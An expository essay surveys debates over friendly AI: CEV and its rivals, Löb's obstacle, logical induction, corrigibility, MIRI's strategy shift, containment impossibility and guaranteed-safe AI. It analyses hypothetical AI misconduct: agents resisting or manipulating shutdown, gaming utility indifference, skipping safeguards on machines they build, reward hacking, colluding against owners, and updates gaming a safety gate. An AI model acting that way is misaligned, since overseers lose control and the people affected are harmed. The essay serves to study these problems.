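Under CEV, the machine would ignore Fred's wish to kill Steve. Ben Goertzel objected to this treatment of Fred. His *Coherent Aggregated Volition* (2010) uses an example about marriage instead of murder. Fred says he wants to marry Susie because she is clever and attractive, but his real reason is that she reminds him of his mother. A future Fred who had outgrown this might be disgusted by the match. Goertzel thought most people would be extremely wary of a machine that told them they didn't really want to marry the person they had chosen. He argued that finding this out for himself is part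 of being Fred.

Coherent aggregated volition (CAV) therefore starts with the goals and beliefs that people actually have. It treats them together, because what someone wants usually depends on what they believe. The machine searches for one set of goals and beliefs that does well on four measures:

- It is logically consistent.
- It is compact, so a short description covers it.
- It is similar, on average, to the sets that people hold.
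- Evidence supports its beliefs.

Goertzel had a practical reason to search for the whole set at once. In experiments with a reasoning program, he had repaired inconsistent beliefs one at a time, replacing each with one that fitted the rest better. The program sometimes ended up with beliefs very far from its original ones, even when a consistent set was close to them. He suspected that CEV could drift in a similar way.

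CAV is easier to try out than CEV, and Goertzel suggested testing it on simple software agents. But it still has to combine different people's wishes, and the result depends on how it defines "similar". Suppose three people want a city to close its centre to cars for 0, 0 and 9 hours a day. The compromise with the smallest average distance from their wishes is 0 hours. If the machine squares the distances before averaging them, the best compromise is 3 hours. If it minimises the largest distance, the answer is 4.5 hours.

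Goertzel regarded these choices as an advantage. He expected different groups to argue about the settings and produce a family of goal systems, and he suspected that CEV would have just as many settings if anyone described it precisely. In 2012 he renamed the idea coherent blended volition because, according to LessWrong's *Coherent Blended Volition*, people had mistaken aggregation for averaging. A blend is supposed to combine different values creatively, as two architects might compromise on a new building instead of the midpoint of their plans. This aim is attractive but less exact than an average.

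CAV removes the dependence on imaginary futures but keeps more of people's present faults, as Goertzel admitted. Its requirement for evidence would correct a false belief about slaves' abilities, but not the values of a slave owner who knew the facts and didn't care.

### Dilemmas that facts don't settle

Adam Keiper and Ari Schulman, editors of the journal *The New Atlantis*, argued in *The Problem with 'Friendly' Artificial Intelligence* (2011) that better prediction or more computing power can't resolve moral conflict. They took an early definition by Yudkowsky, under which a friendly machine does what people ask without causing involuntary pain, death or bodily change, and applied it to a robot babysitter. When a child asks for ice cream, the robot knows that too much fat and sugar is unhealthy, but so is too little fat. The child may not have eaten dinner, or may be very sad. If the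 child starts eating without permission, the robot must also decide whether to use force.

In a more serious case, an armed robot sees one person about to shoot another and can prevent it only by shooting the gunman. Either choice breaks the definition. The gunman may also be a police officer, and the intended victim may be about to kill someone else. Keiper and Schulman concluded that calculating consequences helps only if people agree on how to value them, and moral arguments are usually about how to value them. They said a robot's makers would have to solve all of ethics before they could guarantee that it would act ethically.

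Yudkowsky's CEV was meant to avoid this. Nick Tarleton's 2010 account presents it as an alternative to programming in any particular moral theory. Knowing the facts would also settle more of these cases than Keiper and Schulman suggest. Many parents who disagree about giving their child ice cream would agree if they knew exactly how it would affect the child.

Some disagreements would remain even if a machine could predict everything perfectly. Two doctors might agree that an operation would give a patient five more years but leave them blind, and still disagree about whether to recommend it. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, favour handling such uncertainty with a moral parliament. Imaginary delegates for different moral views bargain over what to do, though someone still has to decide how many seats each view gets.

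The argument rules out any promise of a machine that always does right, whatever goal its makers choose, but it doesn't rule out friendly AI in the more modest sense of a machine that reliably benefits people. Parents trust good babysitters, who haven't solved ethics either, because they avoid the worst mistakes and call when they are unsure.

### Standards instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that preferences are the wrong target even for a machine with one user. A person may have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a rich country with no political freedom. They may not prefer either option to the other, yet not think the two are equally good. If they did, an extra £100 for moving would make them prefer to move, and it probably wouldn't. A utility function can't represent this, because it gives each option a number, and two numbers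 are either equal or one is larger.

Preferences are also a poor guide to what people think is right. Most users might say they would enjoy a language model that wrote new stories using copyrighted material. Adding up their answers would favour such a model, even if many of them thought authors should have a veto. People also adapt their wishes to their circumstances, so someone who has lived under oppression may no longer want freedom.

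Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the people affected by each AI system negotiate standards suited to its role. A self-driving car would follow the rules of the road. An assistant would help its user without harming others. Faced with the choice between democracy and wealth, a good assistant would explain the options without pretending to know which was better. People with very different ideas of a good life can often agree on such standards.

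This criticism is stronger against simple preference-counting than against CEV, which already considers the reasons behind Fred's stated wishes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that nobody knows how to put CEV into practice. Their own proposal has a related weakness, because where people have not reached an agreement, they suggest using norms that people *would* agree to, which also requires extrapolation. This should be easier than the extrapolation in CEV, since it concerns one role at a time.

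Standards for roles work best when there are many AI systems and none is too powerful to control. They offer less guidance on what a superintelligence should do if it could override every other system. Yudkowsky meant CEV to be the single goal in that case, so how far these standards can replace it depends partly on whether an intelligence explosion happens.

### Who decides?

In 2003 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, accused the Singularity Institute of leaving out politics. He expected corporations to build AIs that valued profit and governments to build ones that valued political and military power. He argued that only a strong public movement could force both to protect everyone's interests, through regulation and an agency to monitor AI development. *Creating Friendly AI* didn't rigorously define words such as "good" and "mistaken", so he thought wealthy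 organisations could define them to suit themselves.

In *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003), Yudkowsky answered that "there is nothing to fight over". He argued that anyone who knew how to give a machine a chosen set of values could just as easily give it values that represented all of humanity. He thought anyone who tried to build one that served only their own profits would lack that knowledge and would destroy the world by accident. He also thought nobody could force unwilling programmers to make a friendly AI. He conceded that his theory was incomplete, and that AIs that could not rapidly improve themselves might be a matter of "ordinary politics".

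The reply assumes that technical skill and good intentions go together. Skilled people have often worked for selfish employers, and being able to build a fair machine doesn't give a company a reason to do so. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that every developer with a realistic chance of success has incentives that rule out building an impartial machine. The AI industry of 2026 also looks more like Hibbard's picture than Yudkowsky's. Several rival companies have built powerful models, and each decides how its own should behave. None of those models has set off an intelligence explosion, so they don't test Yudkowsky's claims about machines that do.

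Hibbard's objection applies to every design, since somebody has to build the machine. It shows that a good goal needs political protection, but it doesn't show that no good goal exists.

Even honest builders would have to decide whose wishes count. Yudkowsky proposed starting with the people alive today and letting their extrapolated wishes decide whether to include others, such as chimpanzees. If only 45% of people wanted to give chimpanzees a say, the chimpanzees might not get one, however much it mattered to them. Infants pose another problem, because a six-month-old has no wish to become an adult. Extrapolating only the infant's own wishes might lead to something very unlike a grown human. Yudkowsky saw this as a reason to let other people's wishes affect the infant's future.

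Future people raise a different problem, because the machine's actions would help determine which people exist. If the machine gave full weight to their preferences, it could score well by bringing about a population that was easy to please. If it ignored their preferences, the present generation could use up everything future people needed. Conscious machines, if anyone builds them, would make the problem worse, because a company could make a million copies of one machine overnight and each copy's preferences would count.

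Any procedure for counting people's wishes must first assume whose wishes count. CEV, CAV, Russell's machine and negotiated standards all need that answer from outside the procedure. There is also no common scale for comparing different people's wishes. For these two reasons, no one can justifiably claim to have derived a complete and neutral goal from humanity. These problems don't rule out a single goal that is openly partial, such as preventing the few disasters that almost everyone would reject and leaving people to argue about the rest.

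## Can friendliness be proved mathematically?

Even a modest goal, such as preventing a few disasters, would protect nobody if the machine lost it while rewriting itself. MIRI wanted a machine's goals to survive a billion rewrites, and testing can't show that they would. Being 95% sure that fewer than one rewrite in a trillion goes wrong would take about three trillion tests without a failure. From 2013 MIRI therefore concentrated on mathematics. Its researchers asked how a machine could trust its successor, how it should reason about mathematics it hasn't worked out yet, and how to design a machine that lets people correct it. They and others have proved a good deal about simplified agents, but nobody has proved that a real AI system is friendly.

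### Trusting a successor

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered agents that act only when they can prove the action serves their goal. The two researchers wanted such an agent to approve a very similar successor, which would approve another, and so on, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

Imagine a traffic controller that changes a signal only after proving that the change can't cause a collision. It is due to replace itself with a faster version that has the same axioms and follows the same rule. It can't check every change the new version will make, because it doesn't know what traffic the new version will meet. It could try to argue in general terms that the new version will make only changes it has proved safe, that whatever it proves is true, and that all its changes will therefore be safe.

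The trouble is the claim that whatever the successor proves is true. Let T be the formal system that both versions use. Write ⊢ φ for "T proves φ", and □φ for the arithmetical statement that T has a proof of φ. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved:

If ⊢ (□φ → φ), then ⊢ φ.

In words, if a system can prove "if I can prove φ, then φ is true", it can already prove φ. A consistent system therefore can't prove this about every statement, even though doing so would only express trust in its own proofs. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, points out that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case in which φ is a contradiction, so a system that proves its own consistency also proves a contradiction.

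The proof uses Gödel's method of building sentences that refer to themselves. Assume that T proves □φ → φ, and let ψ be a sentence equivalent to "if T proves ψ, then φ".

1. Suppose T proves ψ. Then T also proves the equivalent sentence, "if T proves ψ, then φ".
2. T can check its own proof of ψ, so it proves "T proves ψ". Putting the two together, it proves φ.
3. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if T proves ψ, then T proves φ".
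4. By assumption, T proves "if T proves φ, then φ". It therefore proves "if T proves ψ, then φ", which is equivalent to ψ.
5. So T does prove ψ, and by the first two steps it proves φ.

Now let φ be "this signal change is safe". The old controller can prove that its successor will make the change only if □φ is true. To conclude that the change is safe, it needs □φ → φ, and by Löb's theorem it can prove this implication only if it can already prove φ. It would have to verify each of its successor's decisions in advance, which defeats the purpose of having a successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle.

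An agent that uses a stronger formal system can trust one that uses a weaker system. Suppose T₁ is T plus axioms that whatever T proves is true, T₂ adds the same about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉₉. After 100 rewrites, its descendant uses plain T and can't approve another. Starting at a billion would allow a billion rewrites, but each machine would have weaker axioms than the last, even though the rewrites are meant to be improvements.

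Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid this descent, such as reasoning about a level k without fixing its value, but they considered the puzzle only partly solved. Too much trust also causes problems. Yudkowsky described an agent whose only goal is that somebody eventually presses a button. It sees no need to press the button today, because its successor has the same goal and will press it. Every successor reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

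The obstacle also depends on demanding proof. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford, noted that it doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, though he did not show that such agents would approve their successors. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility. These agents use versions of updateless decision theory, which roughly means following the plan that looked best at the outset instead of choosing afresh after each observation. In August 2024, in a post listed on LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* page, Abram Demski announced that he was leaving MIRI, so part of this work now goes on outside the institute.

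People also trust their own reasoning without a proof that it is sound, so the obstacle rules out one standard of certainty but not all trust. Under a lower standard, however, small risks add up over many rewrites, which is the problem proofs were meant to remove.

### Cooperation by proof

Löb's theorem also has a constructive use. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code. A program called CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so it would defect against the same program with different spacing. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it.

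Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other, although each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. Let φ be "both cooperate". If a proof of φ exists, both programs will find it and cooperate, so □φ → φ is provable. By Löb's theorem, φ is then provable too, so both cooperate. Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano and four colleagues, including Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, proved this.

A real program can't search for ever. If FairBot looks only at proofs up to length k, two copies still cooperate once k is large enough, by a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Earlier work on this version assumed that a system can check a proof with another proof whose length grows only in proportion to the length of the first. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) shows that any polynomial growth is enough, and proves that such growth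 is achievable.

The result is a mathematical success, but it doesn't make the programs friendly to anyone else. Two machines that can verify each other's intentions could use the same method to cooperate against their owners.

### Probabilities for mathematics

An agent considering a new design often has to guess at a mathematical fact, such as what a long program will output. Ordinary probability theory doesn't help much, because it assumes a reasoner that already knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs, including every digit of π.

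*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI, treats a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if false. If the reasoner gives a statement a 50% probability one day, anyone can buy or sell shares in it that day for 50 cents. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader whose strategy is reasonably fast to compute can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount.

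Suppose the reasoner sees a long series of statements of the form "this remote digit of π is a 7" and prices them all at 50 cents. A trader could sell one share in each of 1,000 statements for $500. About a tenth of them would be true, so the trader would pay out about $100 and keep about $400. The trader could repeat this again and again, so a logical inductor's prices must eventually approach 10 cents, long before it can calculate the digits.

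Garrabrant and colleagues also gave an algorithm that meets this standard. Each day it considers a growing list of possible traders, limits how much each can lose, and searches for prices at which their combined trades would make at most a negligible profit.

A logical inductor can also have sensible beliefs about itself. One example concerns the statement "today's price for this statement is below 50 cents". A share is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The inductor's price settles so close to 50 cents that no fast trader can exploit the difference. A shorter account of the work, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues' *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), adds that logical inductors come to strongly trust their own reasoning.

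Logical induction was probably the most complete solution to a problem MIRI had set itself. But its guarantees hold only in the long run, and a logical inductor's early beliefs can be badly wrong. The algorithm defines good reasoning under mathematical uncertainty but is far too slow to use. It also does not settle how a self-modifying agent should use its probabilities.

### An agent that accepts correction

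If a proof can't guarantee that the goals are right, it might at least guarantee that people can change them. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, called an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. They studied the crudest correction, a shutdown button, and set five requirements:

1. The agent shuts down if somebody presses the button.
2. It doesn't try to prevent anyone from pressing it.
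3. It doesn't press the button itself or get others to press it.
4. Any machines that it builds also obey the button.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Soares and colleagues rejected adding penalties for lying or for blocking the button, because an agent with a reason to deceive would look for a deception that the penalties didn't cover. They compared this approach to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread.

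A simple design gives the agent its normal utility if nobody presses the button, and a separate reward for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose the agent's work is worth 10 and there is a 50% chance that somebody will press the button. By giving up 1 unit of work, the agent can reduce that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%. Its expected utility depends on the reward for shutting down:

| Reward for shutting down | Leave people alone | Discourage pressing | Encourage pressing |
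| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 6 | 8.3 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

With a reward of 2 for shutting down, the agent resists shutdown, and with a reward of 20 it tries to get shut down. Soares and colleagues proved that a low enough reward always has the first effect and a high enough reward the second, if the agent can influence whether people press the shutdown button. An agent that wants people to press the button might even do something harmful to alarm them.

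A reward of 10 works in the table, but the right figure changes whenever the agent's prospects change. Armstrong had therefore proposed utility indifference, which adjusts the reward automatically. If somebody presses the button, the agent receives:

U = U_S + E[U_N | not pressed] − E[U_S | pressed]

- U_S is its utility for shutting down properly.
- U_N is its utility for normal work.
- E is the average it expects, given what it has done so far.

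The correction makes the two cases equally valuable on average. Soares and colleagues proved that this agent shuts down when somebody presses the button, and that it won't give up any normal utility to change the chance of a press. They also proved that, until then, it behaves exactly as if it were certain that nobody will press the button.

That last result causes two failures. Suppose the agent is writing software for construction machines, and making them obey the button would take an extra minute. It won't spend the minute, however dangerous the machines might be, because it acts as if nobody will need the button. This breaks the fourth requirement.

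The other failure involves a coin toss that is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Watching the toss has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. But the agent can build a small arm that presses the button after tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected value of normal work, given no press, is 10. When the arm presses the button, the correction gives the agent the same 10 on average. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the arm can't change how the coin lands.

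Soares and colleagues thought a different treatment of "if" might fix the coin problem, but saw no easy solution to the problem of the construction machines. They also found it hard to define shutting down, since an agent halfway through constructing a building might endanger people if it stopped every crane at once. They concluded that even this small problem remained "wide-open".

Elliott Thornley later proved a more general result about agents that can influence their own shutdown buttons. Under six assumptions about rational choice, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if it keeps running will try to prevent shutdown, and one with the opposite preference will try to cause it. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, accepts the proof but questions how much it shows. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat the things it finds on walks but drops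 them when he asks. An agent might likewise prefer to keep working unless somebody asks it to stop.

Preferences of this kind explain obedience, but a dog that expects the order may run out of earshot. Preventing this requires an agent that dislikes avoiding the order, whereas Thornley assumes that the agent cares about tampering with the button only because of its results. A designer could therefore avoid the theorem's conclusion by giving the agent a direct aversion to tampering. Thorstad also warns that existing solutions to the shutdown problem make agents considerably worse at their work.

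Nayebi (2025) takes roughly that approach in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*. The agent has five separate scores, in order of importance: waiting for human permission, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. Suppose waiting earns 1,000 points and acting without permission loses 1,000, while the task can never be worth more than 10. Then no success at the task could make up for acting without permission.

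Nayebi proves that an agent with suitable weights satisfies the relevant requirements in a one-step game. The proof extends to longer tasks and to agents that create other agents. It also gives an upper limit on the chance of failure if training makes the scores slightly inaccurate. This is progress since 2015, but the proof assumes the scores are already nearly right. Developers must still teach a machine to recognise truth or irreversible effects in new situations. Nayebi also shows that corrigibility doesn't guarantee good results, because people can give bad orders.

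### MIRI changes course

By the time of these later results, MIRI had largely given up hope that mathematics would arrive in time. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) quotes Soares, then its executive director, saying that its main project had "largely failed". He was referring to mostly secret research, begun in 2017, that sought practical foundations for AI that wouldn't depend on gradient descent, the gradual adjustment that trains neural networks. Writers sometimes mistakenly apply his verdict to all of MIRI's mathematics. Soares didn't know whether the fault lay with the team, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. In the same update, MIRI praised some of its newer mathematics, such as Vanessa Kosoy's work on reasoners whose hypotheses may all be false.

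In a broader strategy update in January 2024, MIRI said it now thought it "very unlikely" that alignment research would move fast enough to prevent human extinction, and it put policy and public communication ahead of research. Some of its staff had been surprised by how impressive GPT-4 was and by how seriously politicians and the public took the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares went further than some colleagues and thought people should find ways to enhance human intelligence before attempting technical alignment at all.

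Gretta Duleba (2024), who led MIRI's communications, wrote in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* that the institute's new objective was to persuade the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI systems worldwide. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn* reports that Yudkowsky told the New York Times he would call the book a success if it helped to bring about an effective treaty, and that anything less would be "a sad little consolation prize".

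That November, MIRI's governance researchers drafted such a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It is meant to postpone superintelligence until people can build it safely, and concedes that the political will doesn't yet exist. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the treaty has fifteen articles. The first bans signatories from developing superintelligence, and the twelfth accepts targeted cyber or military operations against facilities that are developing it, if other methods fail. In June 2026, MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) still described "the need for a global halt".

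This change of course is better evidence that the proofs MIRI wanted would take too long than that they are impossible, which MIRI never showed. One reader replied to the 2024 update that perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to the problem, many of them with similar assumptions. That is a small sample for concluding that the problem is hopeless. But MIRI's judgement deserves some weight, because it had worked on the subject longer than almost anyone and its pessimism meant giving up the research programme that had made its name.

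### Can one program check every other for harm?

Some computer scientists have argued that the whole aim is impossible for a more basic reason. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, a paper that a journal published in 2021, based their argument on Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever finish. In outline:

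1. Suppose a checker could look at any program and always say correctly whether running it would harm people.
2. Take any program Q and run it inside a sealed simulation, where it can do no damage.
3. Write a new program, P, that runs Q in this way and opens the gates of a dam above a town if Q finishes.
4. P causes harm exactly when Q finishes, so the checker's verdict on P shows whether Q finishes.
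5. The checker could therefore solve Turing's problem for every Q, which is impossible. So no such checker exists.

The proof is sound, but it applies to a checker that must handle every program. The same reasoning shows that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever print the word "hello", yet programmers can be sure that a pocket calculator won't. Engineers can choose to build programs simple enough to analyse. They can also use a checker that searches for a proof of safety for up to an hour and rejects any program for which it finds none. Such a checker will reject many harmless programs, but it need never approve a harmful one.

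This caution has greater drawbacks when an AI can improve itself. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) consider an automated gate that decides whether an AI may replace itself with a proposed update. They prove that no gate which always reaches a decision can approve every improvement and nothing else, because an update can run the gate on itself, then perform badly if approved and well if rejected. They also prove that a gate that makes random choices cannot be right at least two-thirds of the time on every update.

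Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to a theorem Henry Rice published in 1953. They also show that if the gate judges each update only by its behaviour over a fixed number of steps, and has a finite list to choose from, it can simulate them all and find an improvement whenever there is one. But the improvement is only in that limited test. They construct a series of updates in which each update raises the test score and lowers true performance.

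*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a machine that supervises another. If the supervisor can also rewrite itself, no general method can establish that it will remain a good supervisor, and giving it a supervisor of its own raises the same problem for the new supervisor.

The reply about chosen programs also applies here, since a designer could use a fixed supervisor or allow only rewrites that come with proofs. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agents followed the second policy, even though this meant missing some improvements. Löb's theorem is a more serious problem for them than Turing's, because it can stop them from approving even a safe successor.

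### From programs to the world

Friendliness is hard to prove mathematically because a proof about a program deals with symbols, while friendliness concerns people. The physicist Max Tegmark illustrates this difficulty in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence: The Physics Challenge* (2014) with an AI built to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. The AI begins by encouraging kindness and churchgoing, then learns enough science to conclude that there are no souls. Its goal no longer refers to anything, and its programmers have not specified what it should do instead.

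Tegmark worried that "human" and "life" might turn out to be ill-defined for a machine that understood the world much better than people do. Goals about physical quantities, such as the arrangement of particles or the amount of energy in a region, would stay well defined, but nobody knows how to express a good future in those terms. He is right about this, but such a definition may not be necessary, since people went on using the word "water" for the same stuff after chemists discovered what it was made of. A machine might carry its concepts over to a new theory in the same way, but a proof of friendliness would have to show that it did so correctly.

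In 2024 Tegmark joined David Dalrymple, Stuart Russell, Steve Omohundro and thirteen others in proposing a less ambitious approach, in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It has three parts:

- A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, including what remains uncertain.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, showing that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

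For an insulin pump, the world model would describe how food and insulin affect blood sugar. The specification might require that the chance of dangerously low blood sugar in any year stays below one in 10,000. An AI could design the controller by any method, because the patient would rely on the proof. Nobody would need to understand the AI's inner workings or trust its motives, which is a great advantage over MIRI's agents. The proposal also allows weaker guarantees where a full proof cannot be obtained.

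Critics focus on the world model. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that the most worrying threats, such as an engineered virus, involve systems too complicated to model well enough for a proof. Even a perfect model would need accurate measurements of the real situation. If the patient with the pump took up marathon running, and nobody had considered that when building the model, the guarantee would still be mathematically correct but would have no medical value.

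Computers provide a small example of the same problem. A proof about a program usually assumes that the memory chips keep what the program stores in them. In 2014 researchers showed that reading one row of memory very rapidly could change bits in neighbouring rows, a weakness that attackers later exploited. The chips didn't behave as such proofs assumed, so a program could fail even if its proof contained no error. Engineers could correct the assumption once they knew it was false, but a superintelligence might find such gaps before people did.

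Dickson also doubted that AI would make verification much easier in time to help. That part of his argument has aged badly.

### Proofs become cheap

For decades, few people verified large programs because the work was slow. The proof for seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. Language models can now write many machine-checkable proofs about software, which makes the work much faster.

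People don't have to trust the model that wrote a proof, because a simple, separate program checks every step. The guaranteed safe AI proposal relies on this division of labour. But the properties that people prove about software are usually narrow. A proof might show that a program can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a given size. Ruling out such errors is valuable because they let attackers take over computers, but an email program without them could still deliver a fraudulent message.

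Easier proofs also make it more important to specify the right property. Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, but specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list provably meets this specification. To rule this out, the specification must also require the output to contain exactly the numbers in the input. No proof could reveal the omission by itself, because the person's full intention was not in the formal specification.

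Two conditions are enough to specify sorting, and anyone can see that they capture what the customer wants. Some safety measures are nearly as easy to specify, such as a rule that a program in a sealed test environment must never send data to the internet. Friendliness is far harder to specify, because a specification would have to define what counts as harm and whose wishes matter, and people disagree about both. AI could help by working out the consequences of a draft specification, so that people could reject it if it allowed something terrible. But they would still have to recognise the terrible consequence, and a draft long enough to describe human values would have more consequences than anyone could read.

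## Did friendly AI assume the wrong kind of machine?

Nobody would need to write a formal specification of human values if machines could learn those values from people. The founders of friendly AI mostly imagined a machine that programmers would design part by part, with an explicit goal in its code. Engineers train today's language models instead, and no line of code specifies a model's goals. Critics had been telling Yudkowsky and his colleagues since the early 2000s that they had the wrong kind of machine in mind. In this dispute, it is easy to confuse whether a machine has learned what people value with whether it acts on what it has learned.

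### Learning from smiles

In 2001 Bill Hibbard proposed training a machine's values. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and posture. Engineers would then build what those machines had learned into more intelligent ones, with human happiness as the reward and unhappiness as the punishment.

*The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) quotes much of the argument that followed. Yudkowsky asked how a network trained on photographs of smiling people would classify a microscopic picture of a smiley face. Suppose it scores a real smile at 0.99 and a tiny picture at 0.9, and that the matter in one human body could make a billion pictures. A machine built to maximize its total score could get 0.99 from a smiling person or 900 million from pictures made of the same matter. It will seem to work perfectly while it is too weak to make the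 pictures, but it might fill the galaxy with them once it is powerful enough.

Hibbard found this contradictory because he thought a machine clever enough to take over the galaxy could surely tell a smiley face from a human face.

Yudkowsky answered that the machine might see the difference and still have no reason to care. Its goal is to get a high score from the network, and nothing inside it compares that score with what the programmers meant. They could add an instruction to keep the programmers satisfied, but the machine might then satisfy them by rewiring their brains. Even if the network rejected every fake, the machine would only produce as many smiling human faces as possible.

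Yudkowsky had the better argument about the machine Hibbard described, because its values stayed fixed while its knowledge grew. A designer could let the network keep learning, but somebody would still have to supply the right answers. Trained systems sometimes earn high scores without achieving what the scores were meant to reward, which researchers call reward hacking.

### Build it and see

Ben Goertzel knew the Singularity Institute better than most of its critics. The institute helped pay for OpenCog in 2008, and for a time he held the title of director of research at the institute. In 2010 he wrote "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea", which also appeared on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). The scary idea was that anyone who built advanced AGI without something like a proof of its safety would very probably end the human race. Several readers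 who believed this had told Goertzel they hoped OpenCog would fail.

He couldn't find a full argument for the idea in print, so he assembled one:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so a machine with roughly human values might soon lose all respect for them.
3. An AGI above a certain level would probably improve itself very fast, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
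4. Unless its design was provably friendly, the result would probably not respect people's right to exist.

Goertzel found the first claim plausible and the others unsupported. Human values have changed a great deal over the centuries, which suggested to him that they are fairly robust. He thought intelligence could rise very fast, but only after a gradual approach to a clearly human level. He also doubted that anyone could prove an efficient AGI safe, because he expected any such system to be partly unpredictable.

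His alternative was to build early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and study their ethics as well as their intelligence. People could then decide, with much better knowledge, whether to continue or pause.

AI companies now work in roughly this way, and they have learned a lot about misconduct by studying models too weak to cause a catastrophe. Goertzel's point about robust values is less convincing. Human values changed while humans held them, but that is little evidence of how far a machine's values might drift. His plan also works only if weak systems show the faults that strong ones will have, and if people stop when the results are bad.

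### Tools and agents

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped to run, would not recommend donating to the institute. He imagined that the institute had built an AGI with a formal argument for its friendliness, and that 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the argument. He still put the chance of disaster above 90%, because complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way.

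Karnofsky thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of machine, which he called a tool. Google Maps is an example. It compares possible routes, scores them and displays the best one. The driver can follow it or ignore it, and the program has no reason to trick anyone. An agent would start with the same calculation but then carry out the best action itself. Karnofsky argued that an AGI could run as a tool, and could even help people work out how to build a safe agent.

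Yudkowsky replied that showing people the plan is harder than it sounds. Deep Blue's full reason for moving a pawn would be a tree of billions of positions. If a tool recommended a DNA sequence as a cure for cancer, doctors might have to trust the recommendation without being able to check it. Programmers could score explanations by their effect on the user, but that would favor explanations that produced the effect, whether or not they were true. Yudkowsky also pointed out that plenty of software already acts without waiting for human approval. A car's computer adjusts the fuel mixture, and trading programs buy and sell in microseconds.

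The first version of ChatGPT was close to Karnofsky's tool, since it wrote answers and left people to act on them. Engineers later turned the same kind of model into an agent by letting it run commands in a loop. Whether a language model is a tool or an agent therefore depends largely on what people connect it to. A tool is still safer in many cases, but customers will often pay more for an agent that does the work for them.

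Karnofsky had considered that people might rush to build agents to gain power. He thought anyone that reckless would also ignore a theory of friendliness, so the remedy was security to stop them. He was probably right about the most reckless builders, but many companies that build agents spend money on making them behave, and they could use a good theory of friendliness.

### Would it understand what people meant?

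Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher at Wells College in New York State, took Hibbard's side. His main target was a story in which programmers tell a superintelligence to make people happy and it puts everyone on a dopamine drip. He argued roughly as follows:

1. A machine intelligent enough to be unstoppable would know that its own reasoning can go wrong, because its concepts are vague and it has to cut its searches short.
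2. Its programmers' protests would be strong evidence that its reasoning had gone wrong.
3. To carry on regardless, it would have to treat its conclusions as beyond doubt.
4. That contradicts what it knows about itself. It would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to remove it.

Loosemore thought these stories came from picturing an AI as a logic engine with one explicit goal. He preferred what he called swarm relaxation, in which large numbers of simple parts settle on whatever best satisfies large numbers of weak constraints, so no single badly worded goal could control the system's behavior. He pointed out that about seven billion people had minds of this kind, while no human-level logic engine existed.

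A reader commenting in *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* identifies the gap in this argument, which is that a machine can doubt its reasoning without doubting its goal. If its goal is to make people's brain chemistry match a recorded pattern, the programmers' horror shows that they dislike the plan, but not that the drip will fail to produce the pattern. A machine built to Yudkowsky's 2001 design would have heeded the protest, but only because he wanted its programmers to build in doubt about the goal itself.

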